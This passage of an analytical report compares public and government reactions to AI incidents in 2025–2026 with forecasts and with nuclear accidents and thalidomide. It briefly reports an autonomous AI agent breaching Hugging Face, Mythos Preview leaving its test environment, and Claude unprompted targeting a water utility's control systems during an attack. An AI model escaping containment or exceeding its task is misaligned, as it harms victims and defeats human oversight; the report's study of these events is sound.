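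Some investors thought the talk of a slowdown was a bid for "regulatory capture", in which leading companies support rules that hurt their smaller competitors. The leaders do have that motive, and a pause would suit whoever was ahead. Platformer, whose columnist is engaged to an Anthropic employee, found the complaint weak because the same investors were predicting power cuts and biological weapons from future AI. The motive is also little evidence about whether the danger is real, and OpenAI had not paid the researchers whose report raised the most alarm.

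Others thought the warnings sounded like science fiction. Astral Codex Ten's *Highlights From The Discourse On The Hugging Face Incident*, a blog post that collects the debate of late July, responds to people who think disaster would require AI to do something "magical". According to the post, they once said the same about spending billions of dollars on computing power, which companies then did by ordinary means. This is a fair reply to anyone who calls a scenario impossible, but it does not make any particular scenario likely. Neither the polls nor Congress's actions suggested a panic.

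### Earlier incidents that drew little notice

The essay Digital Spirits says the most surprising thing about the breach was that other people were surprised by it. It lists incidents from the previous nine months that might have served as warnings.

| Incident | Who told the public | Human attacker? | Response in Washington |
|---|---|---|---|
| Campaign by a Chinese state-linked group, disclosed November 2025 | Anthropic, in a dedicated report | Yes | One hearing, shared with other subjects |
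| Breaches of nine Mexican agencies, December 2025–February 2026 | Security companies | Yes | Little or none |
| Mythos Preview leaves its test environment, April 2026 | Anthropic, deep in a 244-page document | No | Little or none to this episode |
| JadePuffer ransomware, July 2026 | Sysdig, a security company | Presumably, in the background | Little or none |
| Hugging Face breach, July 2026 | Hugging Face, then OpenAI | No | Bills, letters, an investigation and the Accord |

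In the Chinese campaign, hackers used Anthropic's coding tool to do 80 to 90 percent of the work in several successful attacks. The story reached front pages, but the resulting hearing in Congress also covered quantum and cloud computing, and by the new year most people had stopped paying attention.

The Mexican breaches did far more harm than the one at Hugging Face. An attacker used Claude and ChatGPT to get into government bodies, including the tax and election authorities, and stole hundreds of millions of records, some of them about victims of domestic violence. Investigators also found that Claude had helped breach a large Mexican water utility and, without being asked, had identified the systems that run its physical equipment as a target, though no physical damage followed. If harm determined how much attention an incident gets, these attacks should have caused the larger reaction,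 at least in the United States.

### Did the messenger make the difference?

Digital Spirits suggests that the Hugging Face breach drew attention because it made a good story and because the laboratory itself, an authoritative source, insisted that it mattered. The Mexican case reached the public through lesser-known security companies, and Anthropic never issued a prominent warning about it. Only specialist publications covered JadePuffer. On this view, better reporting could bring more such warnings to officials' attention.

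The five days between the two announcements give some support to this. On 16 July Hugging Face said publicly that an autonomous AI agent had broken into its systems. The bills and letters all came after 21 July, when OpenAI confirmed it. The second announcement differed only in coming from OpenAI and naming the culprit. Because both changes came at once, we can't tell from the timing which one mattered. Politicians may have listened because OpenAI was speaking, or because they had learned that an American company had lost control of its own product.

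The Chinese campaign is strong evidence that the messenger doesn't fully explain the reaction to an incident. Anthropic announced the campaign prominently and newspapers covered it, but almost nothing happened. Anthropic's own three accidents also support this. It disclosed them days after OpenAI disclosed its breach, and the story was nearly the same, but the letters of 3 August were addressed to OpenAI. That may be because OpenAI's breach was more serious, as Digital Spirits allows, or because it came first.

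The content of the story probably mattered more than who told it, and the most important part may have been whom to blame. In the Chinese and Mexican cases, politicians could blame the hackers and treat AI as their tool. The Mythos episode had neither a human attacker nor a victim to complain. The Hugging Face breach had a victim but no hacker, so OpenAI was left to take the blame. It was an American company with a chief executive whom Congress could summon and state attorneys general could threaten to sue.

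Timing may have mattered as much as any of this. In November 2025 the administration was still hostile to AI regulation. By July it had forced two models offline and delayed a third, and members of Congress had two suitable bills almost ready. The earlier incidents prompted no action at the time, but they may also have prepared officials to take the next one seriously, much as DeLeo and colleagues describe how indicators can build up. The five or six cases differ in all these ways at once, so nobody can separate the causes. Still, the messenger theory predicts that Washington will again do very little if a small security company is the only one to report the next accident of this kind and the laboratory responsible stays quiet.

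## How well forecasts anticipated the reactions

Most published forecasts of how people would react to AI come from two long scenarios, a set of essays, an annual list of predictions, and a few surveys and forecasting sites. Forecasters were generally better at predicting that people would react than at predicting what they would do.

### Scoring rules and their limits

The Brier score squares the gap between forecast and result, so lower scores are better and confident mistakes raise the score sharply. Suppose one person gives Congress a 10 percent chance of passing an AI law by a certain date, and another gives it 40 percent. If Congress passes the law by then, the first forecast scores (1 − 0.1)², or 0.81, and the second scores (1 − 0.4)², or 0.36. If Congress doesn't, they score 0.01 and 0.16.

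When forecasts are scored by squared error, forecasters get the best average score by reporting what they believe. If the true chance is 40 percent, the squared error for a forecast of 40 percent averages 0.4 × 0.36 + 0.6 × 0.16, or 0.24. For a forecast of 10 percent, it averages 0.4 × 0.81 + 0.6 × 0.01, or 0.33.

That difference of 0.09 is small compared with the effect of luck on any one result. It would take about 40 independent questions of this kind for the better forecaster's expected lead to reach two standard errors, a common threshold for ruling out chance. People have forecast reactions to far fewer than 40 independent jumps in AI capability.

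Most forecasts of reactions can't be given a Brier score, because scenario writers seldom attach a probability to each event. Many predictions also lack a clear test. Graders could reasonably disagree about whether a government has become "somber" or a movement is "growing", and even the LEAP panel's carefully worded question about restricted releases ended without a clear answer. Graders are left with verdicts such as right, partly right and wrong, which depend on who is grading.

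### The public used AI more, and worried about it less, than forecasters expected

Fifteen months before ChatGPT appeared, Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who later worked at OpenAI, published *What 2026 looks like* (Kokotajlo, 2021), a story about AI from 2022 to 2026. Kokotajlo wrote a best guess for each year, treating the guesses for earlier years as fact. In the story, hype about chatbots becomes "insane" in 2023 and fades in 2024, partly because most people who want a chatbot already have one.

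The 2023 prediction was right, and impressive for someone writing when the public had barely noticed GPT-3. The 2024 prediction was wrong because ChatGPT kept growing. In an interview (Collier 2026, *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*), Kokotajlo says his forecast that hundreds of millions of people would regularly talk to chatbots in 2026 was too low.

Kokotajlo was most wrong about propaganda. In the story, political campaigns train AI models on polling data to learn which messages change opinions, and online platforms use AI to nudge users away from views the platforms dislike. By 2026 the internet has split into four territories, run by the Western left, the Western right, the Chinese Communist Party and Vladimir Putin. American Christians have their own email service, social network and payment processor.

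Kokotajlo told Collier that he had "basically missed this". He had usually explained it by saying that governments, companies and parties were slower to exploit the technology than he feared, but he was no longer sure. He also thought he had projected the politics of 2021 too far forward. Technology companies were then policing political speech heavily, and he expected that they would use AI to do more of it and that conservatives would leave. Instead, many companies pulled back, some moved towards Donald Trump, and Elon Musk bought Twitter.

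Kokotajlo added that AI propaganda might be as influential as he had predicted without anyone knowing, because the people who run networks of fake accounts don't publish their results. That is possible, but his prediction about separate internets still fails, because they would be hard to miss. The technology he had in mind mostly arrived, but he wrongly assumed that powerful people would make full use of it within a few years.

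Another of his predictions was more accurate. In his story, researchers in 2025 find AI models that will press a "kill all humans" button in a test, but few people are shocked, because other tests produce the opposite result. Researchers did publish many such demonstrations in 2025, and people mostly argued about what they meant.

*How 2025 AI forecasts fared so far* (2025) describes a survey that collected predictions about AI from 421 people between 30 November 2024 and 20 January 2025. One question asked what share of Americans would name computers or advancing technology as the country's most important problem in Gallup's polls at the end of 2025. The median answer was 2 percent. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* reports that the actual share was 0.625 percent.

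A forecast that repeated the latest figure, about 0.4 percent, would have been much closer. Metaculus, a site that pools its users' forecasts, estimated 1.15 percent, which was also too high. Some survey respondents forecast more than 5 percent because they expected job losses and safety worries to make AI a major public issue.

The same survey's median forecast was that the combined revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI would reach a yearly rate of $16 billion by the end of 2025. The result was $30.4 billion, nearly twice the forecast. In contrast, the forecasters overestimated how many people would call AI the country's main problem.

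One explanation is that they expected others to share their fears. Three-quarters of them gave more than a 10 percent chance that human-level AI would lead to something extremely bad, such as human extinction. But AI Futures Project, which Kokotajlo founded, is at least as worried, and its *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports that its staff did better than most on this question. Worried forecasters can evidently still recognise that other people don't share their fears.

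A play-money prediction market on the same question offered seven ranges and at one point put 18 percent on the correct one. That forecast's Brier score, which sums the squared gaps between probability and outcome across all the ranges, was about 0.80. Giving every range the same probability would have scored 0.86, only slightly worse.

Forecasters have since become less confident that the public will become alarmed about AI. In August 2025, forecasters on a Metaculus question (2025) estimated that 19.3 percent of Americans would name AI or technology as the country's most important problem in January 2028. By July 2026 the estimate had fallen to 11.7 percent, which would still put technology about level with immigration in Gallup's poll that month.

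Gallup's question may not capture how most people worry about AI. Saad (2026), *The Issues Voters Say Matter Most This Midterm*, reported that the economy, healthcare and the war with Iran were voters' top priorities shortly before the November 2026 elections. But Saad (2026), *More U.S. Workers Fear Losing Their Jobs to Technology*, found that the share of workers who feared technology could make their jobs obsolete had risen seven points in a year, to 27 percent. A forecaster could correctly predict this fear but misjudge how much it would matter in national politics.

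### Investors

In Kokotajlo's 2021 story, venture capital pours into AI in 2023 and the stock market is "going crazy" about AI products in 2026. Both predictions are broadly right, but the story includes nothing like the fall in software shares in early 2026.

In *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues (2025) tried to be more exact. Their scenario, published in April 2025, follows a fictional American company called OpenBrain as it builds AI that can do AI research. In *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (AI Futures Project, 2026), they compare the scenario's first months with what happened. OpenAI's revenue reached a yearly rate of about $20 billion, slightly above the $18 billion they had predicted. Its valuation reached $500 billion in October 2025, four months later than in the scenario.

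In the scenario, the leading company is worth $2.5 trillion in 2026. OpenAI was seeking a valuation of about $1.4 trillion in late September, so that prediction looks too high, though the year isn't over. The scenario also has the stock market rising 30 percent in 2026. Readers can check this on 31 December, but they will have to choose an index because the scenario doesn't name one.

A correct forecast about technology may say little about how investors will react, as the release of DeepSeek-R1 showed. The State of AI Report, an annual review by the investment firm Air Street Capital, ends with about ten predictions for the next year. In late 2024 it predicted that an open model would beat OpenAI's o1 on a range of reasoning tests and that no competitor would make a serious dent in Nvidia's position. State of AI Report's *AI predictions for 2027* (2026) marks both as right and says R1 fulfilled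 the one about o1. But R1 also set off the crash in Nvidia's shares, which neither prediction would have led a reader to expect.

The review's other financial predictions have been mixed. It predicted that investment in humanoid robots would decline in the year to late 2025 because companies would struggle to find customers, but investment roughly doubled to $3 billion. In 2021 it also predicted that the chip-equipment maker ASML would be worth $500 billion within a year, but the company turned out to be worth about $165 billion.

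### Governments

The State of AI Report also has the longest graded record on policy. By late 2026 it had graded 69 predictions, with 33 hits, 13 partials and 23 misses (State of AI Report, 2026). The table splits these predictions using the review's own labels.

| Label | Predictions | Hits | Partials | Misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy | 7 | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| Geopolitics | 7 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Investment | 4 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
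| Everything else | 51 | 27 | 7 | 17 |

A third of the predictions about policy, geopolitics and investment were hits, compared with just over half of the rest. The labels are loose, however. "Geopolitics" includes a prediction that a laboratory in China would make a research breakthrough, for example. Eleven of the 69 predict that a government, court or international body will do something specific, or fail to. Of these, two were hits, five were partials and four were misses. (This leaves out Nvidia's failed purchase of Arm, which regulators helped to stop.)

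One of the two correct forecasts was that competition authorities would investigate Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI. The other was that governments would make little progress on global rules beyond voluntary commitments. Forecasters can often do well by predicting that not much will happen.

Several of the failed forecasts got the direction right but the date too early. In 2018 the review predicted that access to Taiwanese and South Korean chipmakers would become an explicit part of the trade war between the United States and China within a year. This happened in about 2022, and a three-year error can be as bad as a wrong prediction for someone planning around a policy window.

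The review's staff grade their own predictions, and they warn readers to be suspicious of the ones marked partly correct. Some hits are doubtful too. In 2018 the staff predicted that a major research institution would stop publishing important work because of geopolitical concerns, and they counted OpenAI's decision to withhold GPT-2 as a hit. But OpenAI withheld it because it feared spam and fake news, so the prediction got the reason wrong. Because the staff gave no probabilities, readers can't tell how unlikely each event looked beforehand, and so can't judge whether a hit rate of about half is good.

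Kokotajlo's 2021 story predicted government reactions fairly well. It put China and the United States in a full "chip battle", with export controls, in 2024. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* points out that the controls came in late 2022, so the government moved sooner than Kokotajlo expected. The story also predicted a patchwork of poorly enforced rules on AI propaganda by 2026. More than twenty American states have passed laws on deepfakes in elections, with differing definitions and penalties. Legislators passed these laws even though the flood of propaganda that the story expected to prompt them never visibly came.

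#### A government takeover of AI development

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made a much bolder forecast in his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*. One of the essays, *IV. The Project*, predicts "some form of government AGI project" by 2027 or 2028. In his scenario, frightening demonstrations, such as an AI that hacks critical systems by itself, make the mood in Washington sombre around 2026 or 2027. The leading companies agree, more or less voluntarily, to merge their efforts. Congress provides trillions of dollars for chips and power, and a few hundred researchers move to a secure site. Aschenbrenner doesn't insist on nationalisation and suggests the companies' relationship with the Defense Department might resemble Boeing's.

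He relies heavily on two precedents. In late February 2020 few American officials took COVID-19 seriously, yet within weeks much of the country had shut down and Congress had approved spending worth more than a tenth of GDP. The government took longer to act on the atomic bomb. Albert Einstein wrote to President Roosevelt in 1939, the physicist Enrico Fermi at first received only $6,000 for his research, and the full-scale effort began in December 1941. These cases show that a slow government can suddenly do a great deal, but he chose two in which that happened, so they don't show how often a slow government stays slow.

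So far, Aschenbrenner has been much more accurate about officials' alarm than about a government AI project. Mythos Preview was close to the kind of demonstration he described, and it alarmed officials at once. But the leading companies still compete with one another and raise their own money, and officials mostly wanted early access to their models.

The forecast remains open until the end of 2028. Its phrase "some form of" is loose enough that a generous grader might decide the testing arrangements of June 2026 already fulfil it. A fairer test would be whether at least two of the leading companies do their most advanced training under a single federal programme by the end of 2028, and the United States has barely started to move towards that.

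*AI 2027* predicts a more restrained reaction from the American government. In late 2026 the Defense Department quietly increases its contracts with OpenBrain. Early in 2027 OpenBrain withholds a model that is very good at hacking, but shows it to officials because the executive branch is practically the only body that could stop the company. AI rises from fifth to second among the administration's priorities. The president considers nationalisation but decides to add security requirements instead.

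*AI 2027 Update* (2026), by FutureSearch, a forecasting company that contributed to the AI 2027 scenario's timelines, finds an "unnerving number of parallels" between the scenario and events up to April 2026. One good parallel is that Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview about nine months before OpenBrain withholds its model in the scenario, and for a related reason. The scenario was also right that companies would fear the executive branch more than Congress or the courts. OpenAI delayed GPT-5.6 when officials asked, which is hard to explain otherwise.

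Other parallels rest on a single matching detail. The Pentagon signed a $200 million contract with Anthropic in July 2025, well ahead of the scenario's schedule, but seven months later it labelled the company a risk to its supply chain, whereas OpenBrain stays on good terms with the government. FutureSearch also notes that the Pentagon threatened to use the Defense Production Act, which appears in the scenario too. The scenario's government considers using it to take computing power from weaker companies, whereas the Pentagon wanted to make Anthropic remove safeguards.

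The scenario's forecast about China looks clearly wrong. In the scenario, China's leader begins in mid-2026 to nationalise AI research and merge the best researchers into one group. In reality, Moonshot's new model caused a sharp fall in the shares of two competing Chinese laboratories in July 2026, which would make little sense if the government were merging the laboratories. A secret programme remains possible, but so far there is no public sign of one.

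#### Expert panels and prediction markets

The largest forecasting exercise before ChatGPT, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022, provides little evidence about how well people forecast reactions to AI. In it, 169 superforecasters and subject experts spent months making forecasts and trying to persuade one another. The questions on AI were mostly about its capabilities, its cost and the danger of catastrophe, and very few were about laws or public opinion. The median superforecaster put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 0.38 percent, and the median AI expert put it at 3 percent.

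Those extinction estimates depend partly on how forecasters expect society to react. Two people might agree on everything AI will be able to do and still give very different estimates, because only one expects governments to intervene in time. The headline numbers don't separate expectations about capability from expectations about reactions, and nobody can score them this century.

Prediction markets on AI laws should in principle be better, because they have probabilities, deadlines and usually a clear outcome. But there seems to be no systematic record of their accuracy, and a market's score depends on which day's price is used. These markets also tend to be about a particular bill. Someone who gave California's SB 1047 an 80 percent chance of becoming law in 2024 would have received a very poor Brier score of 0.64, and no credit for the weaker law that followed a year later.

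### Sleepwalk bias and the expectation of indifference

In a 2016 post, *Sleepwalk bias, self-defeating predictions and existential risk*, the researcher Stefan Schubert used the name "sleepwalk bias" for the assumption that people won't respond to a visible danger. One example was Karl Marx, who expected ruling classes to do too little to prevent revolution. Another was the Y2K bug, which threatened to make computers fail on 1 January 2000, but programmers mostly fixed it in time. A warning can also defeat itself, because people who believe it may act to prevent what it predicts.

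Many stories about AI disasters assumed this kind of passivity. Matthew Barnett, who had written about AI forecasting for years, rejected the assumption in *My thoughts on the social response to AI risk*, an essay from November 2023. President Biden had signed his executive order on AI days earlier, and Barnett took it and other events of that year as clear signs that society would give AI something close to the attention it deserved. He concluded that people worried about AI should stop planning for general indifference and work on the particular problems that society would probably fail to solve without them.

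Barnett was right that the indifference of 2020 would not return. The strongest evidence is that the second Trump administration intervened in June 2026 even though it had political reasons to ignore the danger.

Barnett's optimism about how well society would respond looks less well supported. Biden's executive order, one of his main examples, had been revoked by early 2025, and the main federal response to the Hugging Face breach was voluntary. Officials plainly noticed the danger, but it's much less clear that they did enough about it.

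Schubert's idea is harder to test because it concerns whether people do enough to prevent a disaster, and the disasters that writers on AI risk fear most were not expected to have happened yet. But forecasters can also overestimate reactions. Respondents to the 2025 survey expected more public concern than there was, and the State of AI Report predicted that AI "neutrality" would become a foreign-policy doctrine, which didn't happen. Raising every forecast of a reaction to correct for sleepwalk bias would have made these two less accurate.

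Not every pessimistic scenario has this bias. By August 2027 in *AI 2027*, the president is worried that AI systems may betray him, officials have agreed on an emergency shutdown system for datacentres, and diplomats are considering an arms-control treaty. The government races on anyway because it is more afraid of losing to China. The scenario already assumes that governments would be frightened, so anyone who disputes this outcome has to argue that frightened governments would slow down.

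### The AI cases compared

The table sets each reaction beside the closest forecast that someone had published beforehand.

| Case | Who reacted first | Speed | Direction | Main actions | Duration | Forecast and result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo, 2016 | Public and officials in South Korea and China | Two days in Seoul, 16 months in Beijing | Faster development | New funding, China's national plan | Years | None known about governments |
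| GPT-3, 2020 | Researchers and AI companies | Under a year | Faster development | Larger rival models | Years | None known about the public |
| ChatGPT, 2022 | The public | Five days to a million users, four months to Italy's order | Wider use and more caution, then deregulation in the US | EU duties, Biden's order, voluntary commitments | Use and concern lasted; Biden's order did not | *What 2026 looks like*: hype in 2023 (right) that fades in 2024 (wrong) |
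| DeepSeek-R1, 2025 | Researchers, then investors | One week | Competition with China | Fall in chip shares, bans on the app | Three weeks for Nvidia's shares, longer for bans | State of AI Report: open model beats o1 (right); nothing about a crash |
| Claude Mythos, 2026 | Officials and banks | Same day, then eight weeks to an order | Control over releases, protection of the US lead | Early access for government, two models forced offline | Under three weeks offline; early access continued | *AI 2027*: company withholds a hacking model in early 2027 (right, but it happened sooner) |
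| Hugging Face breach, 2026 | AI researchers and members of Congress | Two days to bills, ten weeks to the Accord | More oversight, no slowdown | Bills, letters, voluntary Accord | Still active in December | State of AI Report: AI-driven attack causes an emergency NATO or UN debate (partial) |

The grade for the last of these is generous. The UN Security Council discussed the risks of AI on 23 September 2026, but no one has established that an attack triggered the discussion or that it was an emergency debate.

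Six cases are far too few to support a general rule, and they aren't a fair sample. All are famous, and people remember an advance in AI partly because somebody reacted to it. GPT-3 is the only case with a small public reaction, although many other advances must have gone almost unnoticed outside the field. The cases also affected one another. For example, the officials who dealt with the breach in July 2026 had spent June arguing about Fable 5.

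The forecasts are an even narrower sample. Kokotajlo wrote one of the two scenarios and led the other, and most of the remaining forecasters work in or near the same part of the AI world. People also tend to reread old predictions that came true. *What 2026 looks like* began at a workshop for writing such stories, and a fair estimate of how well the method works would have to include the other stories written there. Kokotajlo challenged critics to find an equally detailed story from 2021 that did better. The challenge is a reasonable defence of his skill, but the best of many attempts would look good even if most of the writers were guessing.

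### Whether people react, and what they do

Forecasters erred in both directions about whether people would react. OpenAI's staff expected far fewer users for ChatGPT than it got, and Kokotajlo expected chip controls two years later than they came. Respondents to the 2025 survey expected more public concern than there was. Forecasters may tend to expect too little reaction from customers and officials and too much from voters, but these errors are too few to establish that.

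The errors about what people would do are more consistent. Aschenbrenner expected a national project, but officials asked for early access. *AI 2027* described the government guarding a favoured company's secrets, but the actual government used a trade rule to take a company's products off the market. Even the LEAP experts who expected an early restriction thought it would come from the EU. Each forecaster had a sensible theory of what a worried government ought to do, but officials mostly did what their existing powers and political alliances made easy.

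Forecasters could separate the two kinds of error by asking two questions. Suppose Ana thinks there is an 80 percent chance that the US government will respond to the next serious AI accident within a year, and a 30 percent chance that any response will be binding. Ben gives 30 percent to a response and 80 percent to its being binding. If they were asked only whether there will be a binding response, both would answer 24 percent. If the government then adopts another voluntary accord, both get a Brier score of about 0.06 and look equally skilled. Separate questions would show that Ben was badly wrong about both whether the government would respond and what it would do. He would score 0.49 and 0.64, compared with 0.04 and 0.09 for Ana.

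## Nuclear accidents, thalidomide and the ozone hole

The AI cases are too recent to show which reactions will last, but nuclear power, medicines and the ozone layer have much longer records. In all three, an accident or a discovery led governments to restrict a technology, whereas Sputnik led a government to speed one up. Some of the rules have lasted more than sixty years.

### Three nuclear accidents

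On 28 March 1979 a valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island power plant in Pennsylvania. The control-room instruments showed it as closed, so the operators didn't realise that the reactor was losing cooling water, and they cut back the emergency supply. Part of the core melted. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on the Three Mile Island Accident* puts the average radiation dose to the roughly 2 million people nearby at about a sixth of that from a chest X-ray.

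The 1986 explosion and fire at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine, did far more harm. About 30 people died within three months, and AI Impacts gives a disputed estimate of 9,000 later deaths from cancer. In 2011, an earthquake and tsunami cut the power to the cooling systems at Fukushima, in Japan. The estimate from models is about 130 later cancer deaths, too few to detect.

| Question | Three Mile Island, 1979 | Chernobyl, 1986 | Fukushima, 2011 |
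|---|---|---|---|
| Who noticed? | American press and public | Workers at a Swedish power plant, then most of Europe | People worldwide |
| How fast did they react? | Presidential commission in two weeks | Two treaties in five months | First German closures within days |
| In which direction? | Stricter safety | More openness about accidents, less building | Different in each country |
| What did they do? | New training, inspections and emergency plans | Treaties; Italy closed its reactors | Germany left nuclear power; Japan stopped and later restarted some reactors; Britain carried on |
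| How long did it last? | Decades, with some later loosening | Treaties still in force | German exit complete in 2023; Japan returned to nuclear power |

### American opinion

Before Three Mile Island, Americans who favoured building more nuclear plants outnumbered opponents by 26 percentage points in the Harris poll. Just after the accident the gap was 1 point. Resources for the Future's *Public Opinion and Nuclear Power Before and After Three Mile Island* shows that supporters regained a 19-point lead by August. Support fell again in the autumn, when the presidential commission published its report, and opponents briefly led. By January 1980 supporters were 12 points ahead. The commission's report revived the alarm months after the accident, much as the outside researchers' report did after the Hugging Face breach.

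Answers to other questions in the same polls changed much less. The share of people who called nuclear plants "not so safe" rose by only 2 points between October 1978 and the week after the accident. Most Americans already opposed having a plant in their own community, by 56 percent to 35, and the accident barely changed that. Pollsters could also move opposition by 40 points by changing how strongly the wording of a question guaranteed safety. Someone who forecasts that an accident will "turn the public against" a technology therefore has to specify which poll question they mean.

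The evidence on how Chernobyl affected American opinion of nuclear power is contradictory, even in accounts of one sociologist's work. *Public Acceptance of Nuclear Power* (Rosa, 2001) describes a public that was ambivalent after Three Mile Island and firmly opposed after Chernobyl. But according to IEEE Spectrum's *Pragmatic Concerns Fuel Nuclear Support*, Rosa's analysis showed that opposition grew in the early 1980s, largely alongside the build-up of nuclear weapons in Europe, and that Chernobyl had little effect. *Talking about Nuclear Power Plant Safety*, by Bisconti Research, a polling firm with private-sector sponsors, also reports only a slight dip in support, which had reversed by the autumn. Perhaps Chernobyl mostly hardened existing opposition. In 1999, 60 percent of Americans still opposed building more plants. Twenty years later, Gallup found them split 49 to 49 on the milder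 question of using nuclear energy.

Three Mile Island drew more attention than earlier American reactor accidents that had killed people. *Lessons from Three Mile Island for AI Warning Shots*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, gives several reasons. *The China Syndrome*, a film about a company's attempt to hide a near-meltdown, had opened less than two weeks before. The accident took up 40 percent of television evening news in its first week, partly because little else was happening. The plant's owner also repeatedly had to withdraw reassuring statements. A forecaster could have known in advance that the public distrusted the industry, but could hardly have foreseen that the accident would come just after the film and in a quiet news week.

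### Did Three Mile Island stop the building of reactors?

US utilities placed their last order for a nuclear reactor for decades in 1978, the year before the Three Mile Island accident. People often say the accident ended the construction of nuclear plants in the country. *Was the Three Mile Island accident in 1979 the main cause* (Koomey and Hultman, 2011) shows that utilities later cancelled every reactor they had ordered after 1973, and that about 40 percent of all cancellations came before 1979. Hultman and Koomey (2013) repeat the finding in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*.

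Their main explanation is electricity demand. It had grown by about 7 percent a year until the oil crisis of 1973, and utilities had planned their reactors expecting that to continue. Growth then fell to about 3 percent. Utilities usually want 15 to 20 percent more capacity than peak demand requires, and by 1975 they had 35 percent more. Interest rates also rose to about 20 percent around 1980, which was ruinous for projects that took many years to build. Some companies had made this worse by starting construction with as little as a tenth of the design finished.

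The other 60 percent of cancellations came in or after 1979, and the accident may have caused some of them. Koomey and Hultman accept that the new rules raised costs and delayed half-built plants. Their data can't show how many of those plants would have survived otherwise. But a campaigner who looked only at the years after 1979 would greatly overestimate what one accident can do to an industry.

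### Did the response make people safer?

American reactors did become more reliable. In 1979 the utilities set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which inspects its members' plants and accredits their training. The number of full-scale control-room simulators rose from 12 in 1979 to 71 in 1988. *Learning by Accident?* (David, Maude-Griffin and Rothwell, 1996) studied 47 plants that were running before the accident. It estimated the risk that an operating reactor would have to shut down unexpectedly, adjusting for factors such as the time since its last refuelling. Compared with 1976–79, the average risk was 20 percent lower in 1980–85 and 49 percent lower in 1986–91. Most of the improvement came at plants that had started with a high risk.

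An unexpected shutdown measures danger only indirectly, although it does strain the equipment and gives other things a chance to fail. The study also has no comparison group of American reactors unaffected by the reforms, so some of the gain may have come from ordinary experience. Project on Government Oversight's *Who the Hell is Regulating Who?* (1996) criticized the NRC for leaving some "high priority" safety problems open for nearly 20 years. The forum post on Three Mile Island argues that INPO did more good than the government's reforms because INPO's staff understood the technology better. That is plausible, but the two arrived together, so their effects are hard to separate. Emergency shutdowns continued to fall, from over 500 in 1985 to about 50 in 2007, according to the NRC.

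Nuclear power looks safer when compared with the power plants that utilities ran instead. Coal smoke kills many people every year without causing a memorable accident. Kharecha and Hansen, two climate scientists who summarised their work in State of the Planet (2013), estimated that nuclear power prevented about 1.8 million deaths between 1971 and 2009, even after counting the accidents. They assumed that fossil fuels, mostly coal, would otherwise have supplied the electricity. Scientific American's *Chernobyl Didn't Kill Nuclear Power* also describes nuclear power as safer than coal per unit of electricity.

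Makarin, Qian and Wang (2024), in *The Political Economic Determinants of Nuclear Power*, estimate that the decline in reactor building after Chernobyl led to the loss of 318 million years of life worldwide through air pollution, 141 million of them in the United States. They warn readers not to take the worldwide figure literally. The US figure looks especially doubtful, because US utilities had stopped ordering reactors eight years before Chernobyl. They could not quantify the accidents that having fewer reactors may have prevented, but they found that countries kept old reactors running past their planned retirement, and that such reactors had more incidents.

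The new safety rules probably made American reactors safer at an acceptable cost. But where coal replaced nuclear power, the change probably killed more people than it saved. People who hope that an accident will lead to restrictions on AI should also consider what would replace the restricted AI, such as AI built by less careful developers in another country.

The rules lasted, but political support for enforcing them strictly sometimes faded. The Nation's *After Three Mile Island* describes how a Republican Congress put pressure on the regulator in the 1990s. In 2026, Straight Arrow News' *40 years after Chernobyl, the US pushes nuclear power once again* reported proposals to let some new reactors go without thick containment buildings and to drop some emergency planning outside the plants.

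### Two treaties after Chernobyl, and no treaty after Fukushima

The Soviet government admitted the Chernobyl accident only after workers at a Swedish plant had detected the fallout. The delay made it obvious that no treaty obliged a country to warn its neighbours. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which had both Soviet and Western members, had written voluntary guidelines on warnings and emergency help in the years after Three Mile Island. In September 1986 its members turned the guidelines into two treaties.

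The treaties passed quickly partly because they required little of countries. Countries had to report accidents that could cross a border and agreed on terms for helping one another, but they did not have to limit or improve their reactors. A treaty on the safety of the plants followed only in 1994, and it relies on countries reviewing one another's reports. Fukushima received the same top severity rating as Chernobyl, but it led to a non-binding action plan. Japan had not hidden the accident, and the warning system already existed, so there was no equally obvious gap for a new treaty to fill.

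Germany and Britain reacted in opposite ways to the Fukushima accident of March 2011. In late 2010 Chancellor Angela Merkel's government had extended the lives of Germany's reactors, overturning a 2002 law that would have closed them gradually. Three days after the tsunami Merkel suspended the extension, and the next day the government ordered the oldest reactors to shut. Later that month her party lost the rich state of Baden-Württemberg to a coalition led by the Greens. By the end of June parliament had voted to close every reactor by 2022, though a gas shortage delayed the last closures until April 2023. The policy was mostly a return to the plan Germany had abandoned a few months before the accident, rather than one invented in a panic.

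Britain's chief nuclear inspector reviewed the accident and found no reason to restrict British plants, and the government went on planning new ones. Few experts would have predicted from the usual evidence that Germany would give up nuclear power and Britain would keep it. In *Why Germany is dumping nuclear power*, Johnstone and Stirling (2015) compared the two countries on the criteria researchers normally use to explain such choices. Britain had the weaker nuclear industry, got less of its electricity from nuclear power and had better renewable resources, so they concluded that anyone relying on these criteria would wrongly have thought Britain more likely to give up nuclear power.

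Politics explains more. Germany had a large anti-nuclear movement with its own party. According to the forum post on Three Mile Island, France's movement had no such ally and failed to stop new plants, even though the French public held similar views. British opinion also gave ministers no reason to change course. GlobeScan's 23-country poll, *Opposition to Nuclear Energy Grows* (2011), found that Fukushima had little effect on views in Britain or the United States. *Public perceptions of climate change and energy futures* (Poortinga, Aoyagi and Pidgeon, 2013) calls British attitudes "remarkably robust", while support in Japan collapsed.

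Makarin and colleagues cite research estimating that closing the first half of Germany's nuclear reactors cost society 3 to 8 billion euros a year, largely from air pollution.

### Thalidomide and the drug law of 1962

The thalidomide disaster led the United States to change its drug law in 1962, although most of the harm happened in other countries. A West German company began selling thalidomide as a sedative in 1957, and doctors in dozens of countries gave it to pregnant women for morning sickness. More than 10,000 babies had severe defects, most visibly missing or shortened limbs, and many of them died. A German doctor and an Australian doctor independently linked the defects to the drug, and the company withdrew it in November 1961.

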